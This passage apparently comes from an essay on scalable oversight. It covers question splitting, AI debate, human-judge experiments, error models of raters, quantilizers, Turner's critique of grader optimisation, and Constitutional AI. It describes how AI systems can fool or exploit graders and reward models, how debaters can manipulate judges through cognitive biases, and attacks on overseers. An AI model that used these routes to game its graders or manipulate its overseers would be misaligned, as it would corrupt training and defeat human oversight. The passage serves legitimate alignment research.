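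Short messages leave an attacker far fewer options. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible messages of *n* words is

$$10{,}000^{n}=10^{4n}$$

There are 10<sup>8,000</sup> possible 2,000-word plans and 10<sup>32</sup> possible eight-word sentences. Most are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many to check. There are only 100 million possible two-word pieces. Christiano estimates that one person, at 30 seconds a message, can test about 200,000 messages a year, so 100 people could test every two-word piece in five years. Testers who deliberately look for attacks should find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random testing would. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 10<sup>8</sup> random queries contain no attack and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10<sup>30</sup>, but doesn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

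Two words are too few for most questions, so Christiano imagines members who can respond only to the billion most common queries. An attacker might still try to write a question whose pieces include a dangerous one. Christiano's argument that this is difficult uses a measure of complexity. Let μ(*Q*) be the probability that someone who picks questions at random, by a broad mixture of methods, comes up with question *Q*. The complexity of *Q* is −log μ(*Q*), so rarer questions are more complex. Half of the time, the mixture picks a random question and then a random piece of it. If every question has *N* pieces, and the questions *Q*<sub>1</sub>, *Q*<sub>2</sub> and so on all have the piece *Q*′ in common, then

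$$\mu(Q')\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

For example, the piece "when did this happen?" could come from a question about whether some event helped cause the Great Depression, or from one about whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Suppose 1,000 equally likely questions share this piece and each question has 16 pieces. The piece is then at least 1,000/32, or about 31, times as likely as any one of those questions, and so simpler. In general, if a question has *N* pieces, a piece is simpler than the question if nobody could guess the question from it with a probability above 1 in 2*N*.

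If a group can split every complex question into simpler pieces, and all the simplest pieces are safe, then an attack on the group must be more complex than the simplest attack on one member. An attack on a group made up of such groups must be more complex still. Christiano concedes that this can't be the right definition of complexity and expects researchers to find a better one.

### What the pieces leave out

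Some skills work only when a person sees the whole input. Dai gives the example of a bilingual person who can translate a sentence but can't list everything they know that makes the translation good, so quality drops if nobody sees the whole sentence. Christiano says that after enough splitting, the group may know no French and be able to recommend only a dictionary. He would still keep splitting, hoping that enough of these limited members could reason well together and relearn lost skills from outside sources.

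Moral judgements often depend on the whole context too. Suppose one member of the group reads that care-home residents may refuse the AI companion, another reads that residents who refuse will move to the annexe, and a third reads that nobody visits the annexe at night. Each fact sounds acceptable alone, but someone who read all three would see that the home is forcing residents to accept the companion. The group can discover this only if a member thinks to ask how the facts combine, and it is hard to write rules for when to ask.

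Dai thought that being helpful is a skill of this kind. To interpret an ambiguous request, a person uses much knowledge about people that they can't put into words. A group working from small pieces would tend to take requests too literally and might not notice the ambiguity. It could try to learn the skill from people outside the group, but it would then face the original problem again, because large questions might corrupt those people and small ones would miss much of what they know.

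A group can also go wrong when every member behaves well. In one of Christiano's examples, the group first asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Both questions are harmless, but together they lead the group to optimise hard for an estimate that may be wrong, with no reason to let the user correct it. Christiano thinks the members would have to understand this danger and deliberately avoid it.

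Short questions are not always safe for value judgements either. The wording that led most of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers to change programs can be as short as "200 people will be saved". Christiano's testers would look for messages that make people stop cooperating, so they could easily overlook one that people answer honestly and cooperatively but with a bias. Splitting therefore protects better against a long, overwhelming argument than against a bias that a single sentence can trigger.

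### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the second method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides which one has won. Developers train both systems to win. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the best strategy. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a false argument once the other debater has pointed it out.

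Debate can also save much human work. Suppose a claim is true only if two smaller claims are true, each of those depends on two others, and so on for 20 levels. To check everything, people would have to answer about a million basic questions. In a debate, the opponent picks the claim that looks false at each level, and the judge answers only the basic question they reach at the end. If the original claim is false, at least one of the basic claims beneath it is false, and a capable opponent can find it. But because the judge answers only one question, a wrong answer decides the whole debate.

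Irving addressed this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute. In the model, *H* is a human oracle whose answer to the same question may vary, and *M* is a procedure that asks *H* many questions and combines the answers. Debate is a shortcut for finding out what *M* would conclude. If *H* makes only random mistakes, *M* can ask more questions until the mistakes cancel out, but if *H* is systematically wrong about something, *M* has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

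The model assumes that *H* doesn't make too many mistakes, but that nobody knows where they are. If μ now stands for a distribution over questions, the assumption is

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[H(x)\text{ is wrong}\big]\le \varepsilon$$

One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is false. Bob also chooses a rule *R* that marks certain questions, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the human answer with any other answer. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions, measured by μ.

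If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the game has an equilibrium in which Alice can win if and only if some argument for the statement is robust to errors in an ε-fraction of people's answers. This helps when Alice defends a false statement and could win only because people answer some questions wrongly. Those questions make up at most an ε-fraction of the total, so Bob can mark all of them and supply the right answers, and Alice loses.

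True statements may lose as well, because Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Alice therefore needs a case that rests on many questions. Suppose ε is 1%, and 5% of all questions bear on the statement. Bob can spoil a fifth of those, and people's own mistakes could spoil another fifth. At least three fifths of the answers are still right, so asking people a large random sample of these questions and following the majority will lead to the right conclusion. But if Alice's case depends on one rare question, Bob can overwrite the answer, so the method gives up some true conclusions in order to block false ones.

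Irving is unsure how much of the guarantee would hold for real debaters, who have limited computing power. Bob also couldn't write out a rule covering every possible question. Irving would get around this by saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever the debate reaches a human question, the developers ask Cliff whether Bob may overwrite the answer, and then reset Cliff to the saved state. They can enforce the limit by running Cliff on random questions from μ and counting how many answers it would let Bob overwrite, which takes no human time. But Cliff has to work out in advance which of a vast number of possible questions will matter.

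### The questions that trained debaters ask

The meaning of ε depends on the query distribution μ, which could be the natural distribution (the questions people ordinarily receive) or the induced distribution (the questions that reach people once developers have trained the debaters to win). UK AISI warns in its post that these may be very different.

Suppose people are wrong about 0.1% of natural questions, and half of those errors fall in one strange class of questions that people always get wrong. That class makes up 0.05% of natural questions. If training teaches the debaters to draw 90% of their questions from it, people will answer at least 90% of the debaters' questions wrong, even though their error rate on natural questions is still 0.1%. The strange questions have become 1,800 times as common, so the earlier bound *k*ε is 1.8, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't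 exceed 1.

Bob's power to overwrite answers doesn't solve this. If the developers measure Bob's allowance against natural questions, he can mark the whole strange class and rewrite 90% of the answers in the debate, so Alice could hardly establish anything, true or false. If they measure it against the induced questions, Bob can correct only one answer in every 1,000, while people get 900 of those 1,000 wrong, so false statements can win. The developers need the first choice for safety and the second for usefulness, and they can have both only if the two distributions are reasonably similar.

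Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording what the trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural distribution. The post points out that a human error rate of at most ε is still an assumption for either distribution.

### Dai's objections

Dai asked how anyone could test that assumption by experiment. For many of the questions developers would want to ask, there is no source of correct answers to compare people's answers with.

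Irving gave two replies. The first was that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and developers who know μ can use such teams to learn something about ε. The second was that developers can raise ε until the system stops making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it slightly. Irving didn't think the second option was great, but he expected developers to have to set several safety parameters this way.

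The first reply works for some kinds of error. If a careful team reconsiders 1,000 quick judgements and reverses 12, that suggests an error rate of about 1.2% by the standard of considered judgement, not counting any bias the team shares. Where no correct rating exists, as perhaps for the care-home residents with merged memories, ε is undefined. The second reply shows developers how much error the system can tolerate before it becomes useless, but it provides no evidence that people make fewer errors than that.

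Dai's other objection was that Bob might overwrite every answer that matters. For example, suppose the human is replaced with an oracle for whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about whether a particular program *T* will stop. Bob can overwrite all the oracle's answers about *T* and closely related programs, because they are a tiny fraction of its answers about all programs. Alice can then win only by proving the result without the oracle's help. Dai assumed that Bob chooses what to overwrite after seeing the main question, as he does in the version with Cliff.

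How much this matters depends on how many independent ways there are to reach an answer. An engineer can use calculations, load tests and the record of similar bridges to support the claim that a bridge is safe. A verdict on the merged residents may depend on one or two questions about what makes somebody a separate person. People rarely receive such questions, so Bob could overwrite all of the answers without exceeding a small allowance. The system would then refuse to approve the plan, which is a fairly safe way to fail, but it would not help with the kind of situation Dai is worried about.

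In a related exchange, Irving argued that a system could still be useful despite such refusals. Before anyone had a replacement for Newton's theory, physicists could see where it was untested and some of the places where it failed. Similarly, AI debaters might persuade a judge that a question lies outside the range where human judgement has proved reliable, even if they can't convey the right answer. Irving granted that this limits what people can use the system for, and that it would not be enough if only a perfect answer could beat a competitor.

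Dai doubted that philosophers know the limits of their theories as well as physicists know theirs. Philosophers have often found flaws in formal theories that at first looked right, and they rarely talk one another out of mistaken positions. Dai hoped that humanity could still make progress in philosophy if left to itself, but thought the process too fragile to withstand much optimisation pressure. Irving was more hopeful about solving the philosophical problems, and thought AI systems could do a lot of good on other questions in the meantime.

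### Checking an AI system's answer

Experimenters who know the right answer can at least measure how well people judge AI systems. In the simplest design, a person sees the system's answer and tries to verify it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions were about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers.

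For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4 (a 2023 OpenAI model), which they knew was usually but not always right, and updated their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer.

Participants who received the suggestions got 73% of the questions right and those who did not got 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 got 75% right. The participants did roughly 1,700 hours of research in total and scored no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer without checking.

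On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Some of this sounds reasonable. If the system is usually right and a search turns up nothing against it, confidence should rise. But it shouldn't rise on average across the wrong answers. If *E* is whatever a person finds, and they judge correctly how likely each finding is, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(E\mid\text{answer right})}{P(E\mid\text{answer wrong})}\;\middle|\;\text{answer wrong}\right]\le 0$$

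The fraction measures how strongly a finding supports the answer. Findings will sometimes mislead, but when the answer is wrong, the evidence should on average lower a person's log-odds that it is right. The rise in confidence therefore suggests that participants misread what they found. Several wrote that they had seen nothing to contradict the AI and so concluded that it was right. This result is limited evidence, because GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions. Confidence also rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the participants' research had some value.

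The suggestions themselves were mediocre. For the 12 wrong answers, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions, on average, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Recchia and colleagues accept that better methods, or expert judges, might get stronger results.

They also reanalysed an influential 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and co-workers, in which people who could talk to an AI system beat both unaided people and the system alone. On factual questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the system than those who ended up with the wrong one. They may simply have answered when they knew the answer and trusted the system when they didn't. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the system is right 75% of the time on the rest. Together they will score 82.5%, although the person has not caught a single mistake. This advantage disappears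 once the system knows everything the person knows. (In the 2022 study's other task, which involved long stories, the reanalysis found no such pattern.)

### Debates with human judges

In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people did better when they saw arguments for both answers. The 192 participants talked to a weaker model that was right 75% of the time on its own. Those who only talked to it scored 69%, significantly worse than the model. Those who also saw its arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not clearly worse than the model but no better than trusting it.

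A more recent model and longer debates produced a larger improvement. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and pictures of black holes. They balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

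Judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the two statements, chosen in advance, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Most of the gain from debate may have come from giving people the opposing case, which a single adviser did not provide. Judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate, so an ε of 1% would have been far too low for them.

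Carro and colleagues also tried several ways of combining judges. Weighting each judge's vote by their confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting small groups discuss the debate for a few minutes did not help. When the researchers kept only answers given with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75%, but only 27.6% of the answers remained. A developer could use such a filter to drop doubtful labels, but it would keep the errors that people are sure about.

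Debate can help people with strong opinions too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 on factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

These debaters were instructed to argue for a statement, but nobody asked them to exploit the judges' biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied what happens when one side does. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to be longer or to use logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon or anchoring, which means giving an early piece of information too much influence. Each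 of the 369 judges read one debate and chose a suspect.

On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No technique had a statistically significant effect by itself. Only 30% of participants identified the side using a manipulative technique. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

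Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the rewriting changed at least one of six AI judges' verdicts and moved none the other way. This was a weak search for manipulative arguments, with AI judges standing in for people, and training against human verdicts would be a much stronger one. But the researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not object to the jargon or expose the fallacy. People who noticed the manipulation resisted it better, so an opponent trained to point it out might remove part of the effect. *Can we trust the judge* describes a similar proposal, in which developers keep one debater fixed and train the other to find flaws that a human judge might miss.

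The same experiment found an even larger difference between speaking orders, but differences between the stories may explain it. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Each story always used the same order, so these figures compare two stories with two others, and the pair with the lower score may have had a more convincing innocent suspect. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write at the same time and then swapping the order of their arguments.

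Researchers have also tested debate with AI judges, which is much cheaper. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) reports that training a system against an AI judge teaches it to fool the judge, and that adding an opponent reduces this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also tested debate as a source of training rewards. But *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that debate, like every other method it tested, became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

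We can't safely assume that people would respond to debate as AI judges do. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered a small open model's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other judges showed no significant change in accuracy when the researchers had not first given them a false belief.

### Facts and values in these experiments

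Every experiment here with human judges used questions of fact. The law, surgery and Lojban questions had expert-verified answers, and the detective stories came with a solution. Carro and colleagues explain that debate researchers rely almost entirely on such questions because otherwise they couldn't measure accuracy. They know of one exception, their own earlier study, which used subjective questions. It measured how persuasive AI debaters were when arguing for or against their own prior beliefs, but not whether the judgements improved.

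The results therefore apply most directly to value judgements that are wrong because of a false belief. A debater could tell the care-home rater that no nurse sleeps in the building, and she could check. If the debaters agree on all the facts but disagree about how much loneliness matters compared with falls, she has nothing to check. Explicit reasoning might still help her, as Shah argued against Dai, but these experiments don't test that or estimate ε for questions about values.

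Researchers could test part of this without knowing the right answer by giving two groups of judges the same debate about Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease problem, with different wording for each group. If the gap between the groups' choices shrank from the 47 percentage points found among philosophers to 10, the judges would be less sensitive to wording, which shouldn't matter. They would also have to vary who argues for which program and how skilfully, because a debater who persuaded everyone to choose the same wrong program would also close the gap.

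## Alternatives to treating human ratings as ground truth

Splitting questions into pieces and staging debates both change what a rater sees, but they still treat the rater's verdict as the right answer. Developers could instead use ratings for less demanding purposes, or build systems that depend on them less. Researchers have made five main proposals of this kind. Each addresses a different part of Dai's 2024 argument that human labels and adversarial training won't produce a rating function that is safe to optimise without limit.

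### Ratings as evidence about values

A developer could treat a rating as a measurement that reflects both the value of a situation and the rater's errors. If the developer knows how raters go wrong, even a wrong label is useful, just as a doctor who knows that a thermometer reads one degree too high can still use it. This conflicts with part of Dai's premise 3, that adversarial training needs a correct label for every attacked input.

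If *V* is the correct score for a plan and *h* is the rating it receives, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(V\mid h)\;\propto\;P(h\mid V)\,P(V)$$

Here *P*(*V*) is what the developer believed about the score beforehand. *P*(*h* | *V*) is the error model, which gives the probability of each rating for a plan of a given value.

In the care-home example, the plan's correct score is 4, and its opening story raises ratings by 2 points. Before seeing any ratings, the developer expects a score of about 5, with a standard deviation of 2. Then 25 raters give the plan an average of 6. If the error model allows only for random noise, the developer will estimate 6.0, give or take 0.3, which is 2 points too high despite the small margin of error. An error model that includes the story's effect gives 4.0. If the developer knows only that the effect is about 2 points, give or take 1, the estimate is 4.2, give or take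 0.9, and a million more raters would hardly reduce that uncertainty.

The usual formula for fitting reward models already includes an error model, which assumes that raters mostly pick the better answer and that their mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that repeated mistakes in the same direction bias estimates based on this assumption.

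The developer could measure the story's effect by removing it for half of the raters, but comparing two wordings doesn't show which group is right. Perhaps raters who see only the plain document underestimate how bad loneliness is, and the story corrects this. The developer needs another reason to subtract 2 from one rating instead of adding 2 to the other.

### Why more data doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of observation can supply that reason. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which states how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The resulting behaviour is the policy π = *p*(*R*). An observer who wants to infer *R* from π has to use

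$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

and can't compute the sum without *P*(*p*), a prior view of how people tend to reason. If any planner is allowed, every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour that the observer saw.

Suppose a rater gives the care-home plan a 6 with the story and a 4 without it. She may care about the residents and be biased by the story. Or she may make no mistakes and value plans that open with touching stories. She might also value nothing and rate by reflex, or hate the plans she rates highly and always choose the opposite of what she wants. With a suitable planner, meaning a model of how her values lead to her ratings, each explanation predicts the same ratings for every plan in every wording.

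When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The explanation that she wants exactly what she does adds only a line or two to that minimum. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

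Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from what she wants to avoid. This part of the result is firmer than the claim that sensible explanations are longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments and label a conjecture. Both claims assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

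They propose adding "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about values or rationality that observation alone can't provide. People evidently share many of these, because they constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. For ratings, a developer might assume that the order of the pages is never a reason to prefer a plan, or that a rating counts as a mistake if the rater withdraws it after learning how a program selected the plan.

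A developer can ask the rater which of her ratings were mistakes, but her answer is also behaviour, and the developer has to assume that it reflects her values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people sometimes revise their view of what is rational when someone argues with them. Still, it seems a modest assumption that people are usually right when they calmly say that a story misled them. The theorem only rules out learning values without any assumptions, so a developer could still learn them with a few good ones.

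Strong optimisation is a harder problem for error models. Developers can measure raters' biases on the plans they have, but a program that searches for the highest corrected score will favour plans that exploit a bias the error model leaves out or underestimates. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner, quoting an older article on the problem, argued that a wide enough search will find any large flaw in the prior or estimated errors of a Bayesian correction. Dai's premise 1, that a rating function that is nearly always right is unsafe as the target of a powerful search, therefore applies to corrected ratings too.

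An error model may be more useful for identifying situations a system should avoid. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that their framework can define manipulation as pushing people into situations where their behaviour serves their own values very badly. A system with even a rough error model could avoid such situations without knowing the correct rating for any of them.

### Sampling from a trusted source

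A developer can also accept that ratings contain unknown errors and limit how hard the system searches. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need for it with a system that maximises its stock market winnings even if this accidentally causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a score *U* and a base distribution *D* of actions that developers trust on the whole, such as the actions competent people take. It ranks the actions in *D* by their scores, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. For example, if experienced managers write 10,000 plans for the care home, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest predicted ratings. With *q* = 1, it imitates the managers. As *q* approaches zero, it approaches picking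 the highest-scoring plan they might ever write.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, sets out the property that makes this safer. If *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses action *a*, then

$$Q(a)\;\le\;\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

The actions the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of *q* under *D*, so it multiplies each one's probability by 1/*q* to make the total 1. The earlier *k*ε bound therefore applies with *k* = 1/*q*. If the expected hidden loss (harm that the score misses) is *c* under *D*, it is at most *c*/*q* under the quantilizer.

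Suppose that one in 100,000 of the managers' plans would be a disaster, with a loss equivalent to 1,000 rating points, and that raters can't see this. The expected hidden loss from an ordinary plan is then 0.01 points. Suppose also that the ratings are otherwise accurate and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table shows what different values of *q* would guarantee on average.

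| *q* | Average gain over an ordinary plan | Largest expected loss from disasters | Guaranteed net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

Lowering *q* from 0.1 to 0.01, or from 0.01 to 0.001, adds less than one point to the average gain but multiplies the possible loss by ten. In this example, the guarantee is best when *q* is a little above 0.02. A developer who doesn't know how common disasters are can't calculate the best value, but may still be able to tell that 0.001 is reckless.

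The bound holds even if raters give every disaster a 10, because it depends only on how often the trusted source produces disasters. Dai's premise 5, that people may have adversarial examples in their own value judgements, could therefore be true without weakening the bound. The proposal conflicts instead with the second half of Dai's premise 2, that developers may have to allow a very capable system to do anything, because a quantilizer can choose only actions that the trusted source might have chosen.

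Choosing the best of *n* samples is similar to quantilizing, and a commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, describes it as simpler and almost as good. Keeping the best of 100 plans has the same safety bound as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, but its average gain in the example would be 2.51 points instead of 2.67. The commenter thinks the important part of Taylor's work is the theorem that no method gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer if developers know only that a trusted source has a limited expected loss.

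Carey shows that this theorem applies only when the part of an action's value that the score leaves out can be very bad but not very good. If the hidden harm has a known limit, it is better either to imitate the source or to maximise the score. If actions can have enormous hidden benefits as well as harms, only imitation has any guarantee. For example, the managers who write dull plans might also tend to repair the fire doors, which raters never notice. Selecting highly rated plans would then lose some of these repairs, which helped make the source trustworthy.

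Carey tested quantilizers in three simple simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards but was scored on leaning forwards, so a standard learning agent leaned over and fell. In another, a pinball player could score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing, and they beat the score-maximising agents in all three tasks. With *q* = 0.01, the hopping robot did substantially better than a plain imitator, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and that a network trained on a limited number of recordings only approximates one.

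The main objection to quantilizers is that they can't do much that their trusted source wouldn't do. If only one manager in a billion would think of some excellent plan, *q* has to be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to find it reliably, and the bound becomes useless. One critic calculated that a quantilizer is about as capable as a perfect optimiser that can use only log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits to specify its choice, and called the idea a failure for that reason. For *q* = 0.001, that is about ten bits. This is plenty for many purposes, since the best of a thousand competent plans is usually much better than a typical one. But a quantilizer won't help anyone who needs a plan far beyond what people could produce.

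Repeated use weakens the guarantee too. If a system makes ten decisions in a row, each with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10 billion times more likely than under the trusted source. Developers can avoid this by ranking whole courses of action instead of single steps, but then they need a trusted distribution over those courses. A language model trained only to predict human text might supply one, but a participant in a discussion published by the research organisation Forethought said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

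### Agents that don't aim at a high rating

Turner would remove the search for high ratings altogether. Grading is robust if no plan the system could think of would receive an undeserved top mark. Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural" in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022).

Turner's main illustration is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard, and in the other she makes him care about working hard. The two boys behave alike at first, but the first boy gradually learns what raises his mother's evaluations. For example, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so he spends more time near the gym. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might find an argument or a string of symbols that made her give him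 an absurdly high mark. The second boy has no reason to look for such things, because fooling his mother or himself wouldn't get any work done.

On this view, the danger comes from motivating a system by a judge's output. Turner thought it about 95% likely that developers would never train a judge that an equally intelligent system couldn't fool. The problem applies even to simple goals, because a powerful enough search would also fool a judge of whether the system had planted some flowers. A system that cared about the flowers wouldn't need such a judge. Its values wouldn't have to be precise or reliable in every situation, because no part of the system would be searching for the situations where they fail. Turner compares it to a man who is kind except when he visits one particular holiday home, and who stays away from the house if he knows this about himself.

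Turner agrees with Dai's premise 1 but rejects the assumption behind premise 2 that the AI system attacks the function that rates its plans. Developers could still use ratings in training, to reward what the system actually does. They would then need good ratings for the situations that occur in training, but not for every plan the system might imagine. For example, if a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible plans, but a developer might reward only a few million attempts.

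Rohin Shah replied that Turner had compared a flawed judge with perfectly instilled values. If the mother makes a small mistake while teaching her son, she may get a boy who values challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Turner's essays also use the example of a system meant to make diamonds. Shah pointed out that people might accidentally reward it for a picture of diamonds, or for thoughts about pretty transparent rocks, and that it might later fill the universe with quartz. Such a system would be pursuing its mistaken values as hard as it could, without trying to fool anybody.

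Turner answered that values don't have to be exact. Someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but a system that cared only about evaluations of diamonds would not. Shah accepted that losing one small part of a value does little damage, but worried that the system might acquire a wrong value. Another critic thought Turner had only hidden the conflict. If the programmer and the system understand "diamond" differently, the programmer will think the system is exploiting a loophole when, by its own definition, it is finding a clever way to make diamonds.

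Shah also argued that a system with good values can run into strange cases without looking for them. A diamond factory might save energy by allowing slightly more impurities, and the system would have to decide how impure a diamond can be. Every search for greater efficiency would then test the limits of what it counts as a diamond. But a system that values diamonds would try to get the answer right, rather than accept any answer that scores well, as a system that values its score would.

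Turner's proposal requires far fewer ratings to be right, but it still requires some. Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, and those were answers the model actually gave. If raters repeatedly reward flattery during training, the system may come to value flattery for its own sake. Premise 5 therefore still matters while the system is forming its values. The mother also can't tell from early behaviour which boy she has raised, for much the same reason that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't infer a person's values from their actions.

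### Written principles and AI graders

AI developers have taken a more practical approach, known as Constitutional AI, in which they write down what they want and have an AI system judge whether answers comply. In the basic version, the system reads a request, two possible answers and a principle, and chooses the answer that fits the principle better. Developers then train a model on these choices as they would on human ones.

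According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company began using Constitutional AI to train its Claude models in 2023 and has since given the constitution a larger role. Claude now uses the document to write conversations for training, produce answers in line with its values and rank possible responses. Anthropic can train future versions of Claude on this material, so each model helps set the standard for later ones. The company released the full text of *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for anyone to use. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the new version relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles, but keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

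Dai's premise 4 is that developers would have to ask people about arbitrary situations at great cost. AI graders remove most of that burden. A thousand copies of a grader that takes one second per case could label a million cases in about 17 minutes.

Another advantage of written principles is that the people writing them can take months, consult others and publish the result for criticism. They also think about general questions instead of a plan that a search has built to please them. Before seeing the care-home plan, for example, they can decide that a touching story shouldn't excuse a lack of night nurses. Hard constraints go further, because no score is supposed to outweigh them.

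A grader still has to apply the principles to each case, and errors can return at this step. A constitution might require the consent of everyone a plan affects. If the care-home companion has merged the residents' memories, the grader has to decide how many people there are to ask, and the principle doesn't specify how to count them. The grader learned to interpret words like "consent" from human writing and ratings, so it may share people's errors and add some of its own.

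Training can also reward a system for exploiting its grader's errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) gives its researchers' subjective estimates of the risk that a system would exploit an AI helper under various training methods. It rates the risk high when the helper supplies the training signal, as a reward model or an AI judge does, because fooling the helper then directly raises the system's score. It rates the risk low to medium for imitation learning. A system has less incentive to fool a helper that only checks it after training, although some incentive returns if developers use the results to decide which training runs to keep.

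Researchers also have experimental evidence that skill doesn't guarantee robustness. They trained an attacker against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The attacker won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. Playing Go isn't the same as making value judgements, but KataGo should have been unusually hard to attack, because it was built to withstand opponents who are trying to beat it.

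Brown-Cohen and Kenton's work on AI judges and Shapira and colleagues' tests of reward models provide more relevant evidence that systems can exploit graders. Neither shows how often systems exploit a grader that can consult a long constitution and has time to reason about it.

Being able to run an automated grader millions of times helps defenders as well as attackers. A person tires after judging a few hundred strange cases, but developers can keep searching for the grader's mistakes and retrain it on what they find. To do this they need to recognise the mistakes, so they still need the correct labels that premise 3 requires. They can get those labels when a grader passes a program that doesn't work, but doing so is much harder when it approves an alien situation that people also like.

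In a related dispute about AI supervision, sceptics argued that developers can't train AI supervisors on plans as complex and dangerous as the ones they will eventually have to judge. Paul Christiano replied by asking what would let the planning system generalise to such plans if the supervisors could not. This reply is strong for facts and predictions, since both systems could learn from the same evidence, but weaker for values, because events seldom correct mistaken value judgements.

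### Working out how to reflect correctly

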